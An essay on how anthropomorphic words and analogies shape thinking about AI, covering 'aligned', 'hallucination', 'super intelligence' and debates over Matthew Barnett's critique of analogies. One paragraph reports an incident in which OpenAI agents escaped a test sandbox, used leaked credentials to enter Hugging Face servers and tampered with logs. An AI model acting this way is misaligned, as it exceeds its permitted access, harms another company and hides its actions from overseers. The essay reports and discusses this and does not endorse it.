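Scientists in every field borrow ordinary words, often harmlessly. Physicists use "work" for force times distance, and the formula prevents most misunderstandings. The "temperature" setting of a language model is safe for the same reason. A borrowed word causes trouble when a conclusion depends on its everyday meaning. Someone might argue, for example, that a model will look after people's interests because it is aligned. If "aligned" means only that the model scores well with a grader trained on people's preferences, the conclusion needs further evidence.

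Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that verbs can have a similar effect. The sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" casts the program as a speaker. They recommend describing each AI system one capacity at a time, based on what it has been shown to do. Like LaCroix and colleagues, they make a good case that wording could mislead people, but experiments are needed to find out how many people it misleads.

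### "Super intelligence" at the United Nations

In September 2026, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that AI should be called "super intelligence" and that whoever wins it "wins". *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) argues that such language distorts people's understanding, misdirects their concern and leads to poor regulation. Sinha traces the habit to the field's beginnings. John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955 largely to set his project apart from cybernetics, and people have compared computers with human minds ever since.

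The criticism of Trump's phrase is fair. "Super intelligence" sounds like a single prize, and "wins" implies a race with a finish line, but the speech did not define either. A government that accepts the race metaphor has a reason to hurry, even though no one has shown that coming first would bring a lasting advantage.

Sinha also objects to the terms "rogue agency" and "sandbox breakouts" in reports on the Hugging Face intrusion. In plainer terms, OpenAI's agents got past the barriers around a test, used leaked credentials to enter another company's servers, and tampered with logs. This description is more informative but hardly more reassuring, so better language would not remove the case for regulating such systems.

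"Hallucination" is a poor word for a language model's invented answers, but plain descriptions can be wrong too. Sinha writes that a language model performs exactly the same operation whether its answer is true or invented. This leaves out a difference that Lindsey and colleagues found inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines by default to answer questions about people, and features that respond to familiar names switch this off. It can invent an answer when a name activates those features but the model has little information about the person.

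### Can people do without analogies?

Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argued in 2024 that people who warn about AI often use analogies as arguments without checking that they fit. He accepts analogies that explain or illustrate an idea, but he thinks a writer who uses them to support a forecast should collect all the relevant cases, including those that count against it.

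One comparison Barnett criticized came from a podcast and was passed on by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. It likens training an AI system to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could maul its owner as an adult. Barnett asked why anyone should think of a chimpanzee instead of a golden retriever. The example shows that good treatment does not guarantee a safe adult, but it does not show how often AI systems would turn out like chimpanzees.

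Some of Barnett's readers replied that people facing new problems have little besides analogies to reason from, because nobody has a detailed theory of systems that don't yet exist. Barnett called his own expectations a simple extrapolation of current trends, but someone has to decide which trends to extend and why they should continue. The readers' reply is a good one for future systems, but it is weaker wherever researchers can test a claim on present ones, as they did when they changed o3's beliefs about its grader.

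Others answered that an analogy can start an investigation. Someone who compares aligning AI with steering a rocket could list what makes rockets hard to steer, then check whether each item has a counterpart in AI. A missing counterpart may reveal something useful about AI. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) gives an example of such a check. It favors comparing the training of neural networks with human learning rather than with statistics. Pupils learn best when easy lessons come first, so the comparison suggests that networks should too, but the essay reports no convincing demonstration that they do. It recommends specifying which aspect of AI is like something else, so that readers don't assume the rest is too.

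A third reply was that avoiding open analogies can produce hidden ones. Barnett had described future AI systems as born into human society, shaped by people and befriending many millions of them. He called this a picture, not an argument, but a critic said it made readers think of children. A reader who had been thinking of aliens might find the same facts sinister. The critic added that an open comparison is easier to challenge because everyone can see it.

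People probably can't think about unfamiliar things without comparing them to familiar ones, and Barnett did not ask them to. The replies do not refute his main point, which is that a comparison without a mapping does not support a forecast, whether or not the writer states the comparison openly.

### Pairing each analogy with a rival

One reply to Barnett suggested, as a compromise, that writers who use an analogy also offer a plausible rival and explain why theirs fits better or where AI falls between the two. They would then routinely check whether an equally good analogy leads to the opposite conclusion.

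Pairing two metaphors works well when they disagree about something people can check. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which stitch together pieces of text they have seen without regard to meaning. A competing metaphor is a pupil who learns a method. The two should differ on new arithmetic problems, since a parrot can repeat only what it has heard. The pupil is the better comparison for GPT-3 on three-digit subtraction. According to *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them*, the largest version of the model got 94 per cent of these problems right. When OpenAI searched the training data for 2,000 of them, it found only two.

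Comparing a metaphor with a rival fails if the writer chooses a weak rival. In the interview that mentioned the chimpanzee, the alternative was a tool like Google Maps, and Barnett complained that few well-informed optimists think of AI that way. Letting an opponent choose the rival would be fairer. Two rivals can also share a mistake. The chimpanzee and the golden retriever both inherited hunger, fear and attachment from their ancestors, so a debate over which one AI resembles leaves out whether an AI system has drives of that kind. Saying that AI falls somewhere between the two doesn't help much either, because there is no scale on which to place it.

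An experiment could test whether pairing an analogy with a rival one helps readers. One group would read the first analogy, a second the rival, a third both, and a fourth a plain account of the same facts. Each person would then give an opinion and name one finding that would change it. If pairing works, people who read both analogies should form opinions close to those of people who read the plain account, and should more often name the fact on which the two analogies disagree.
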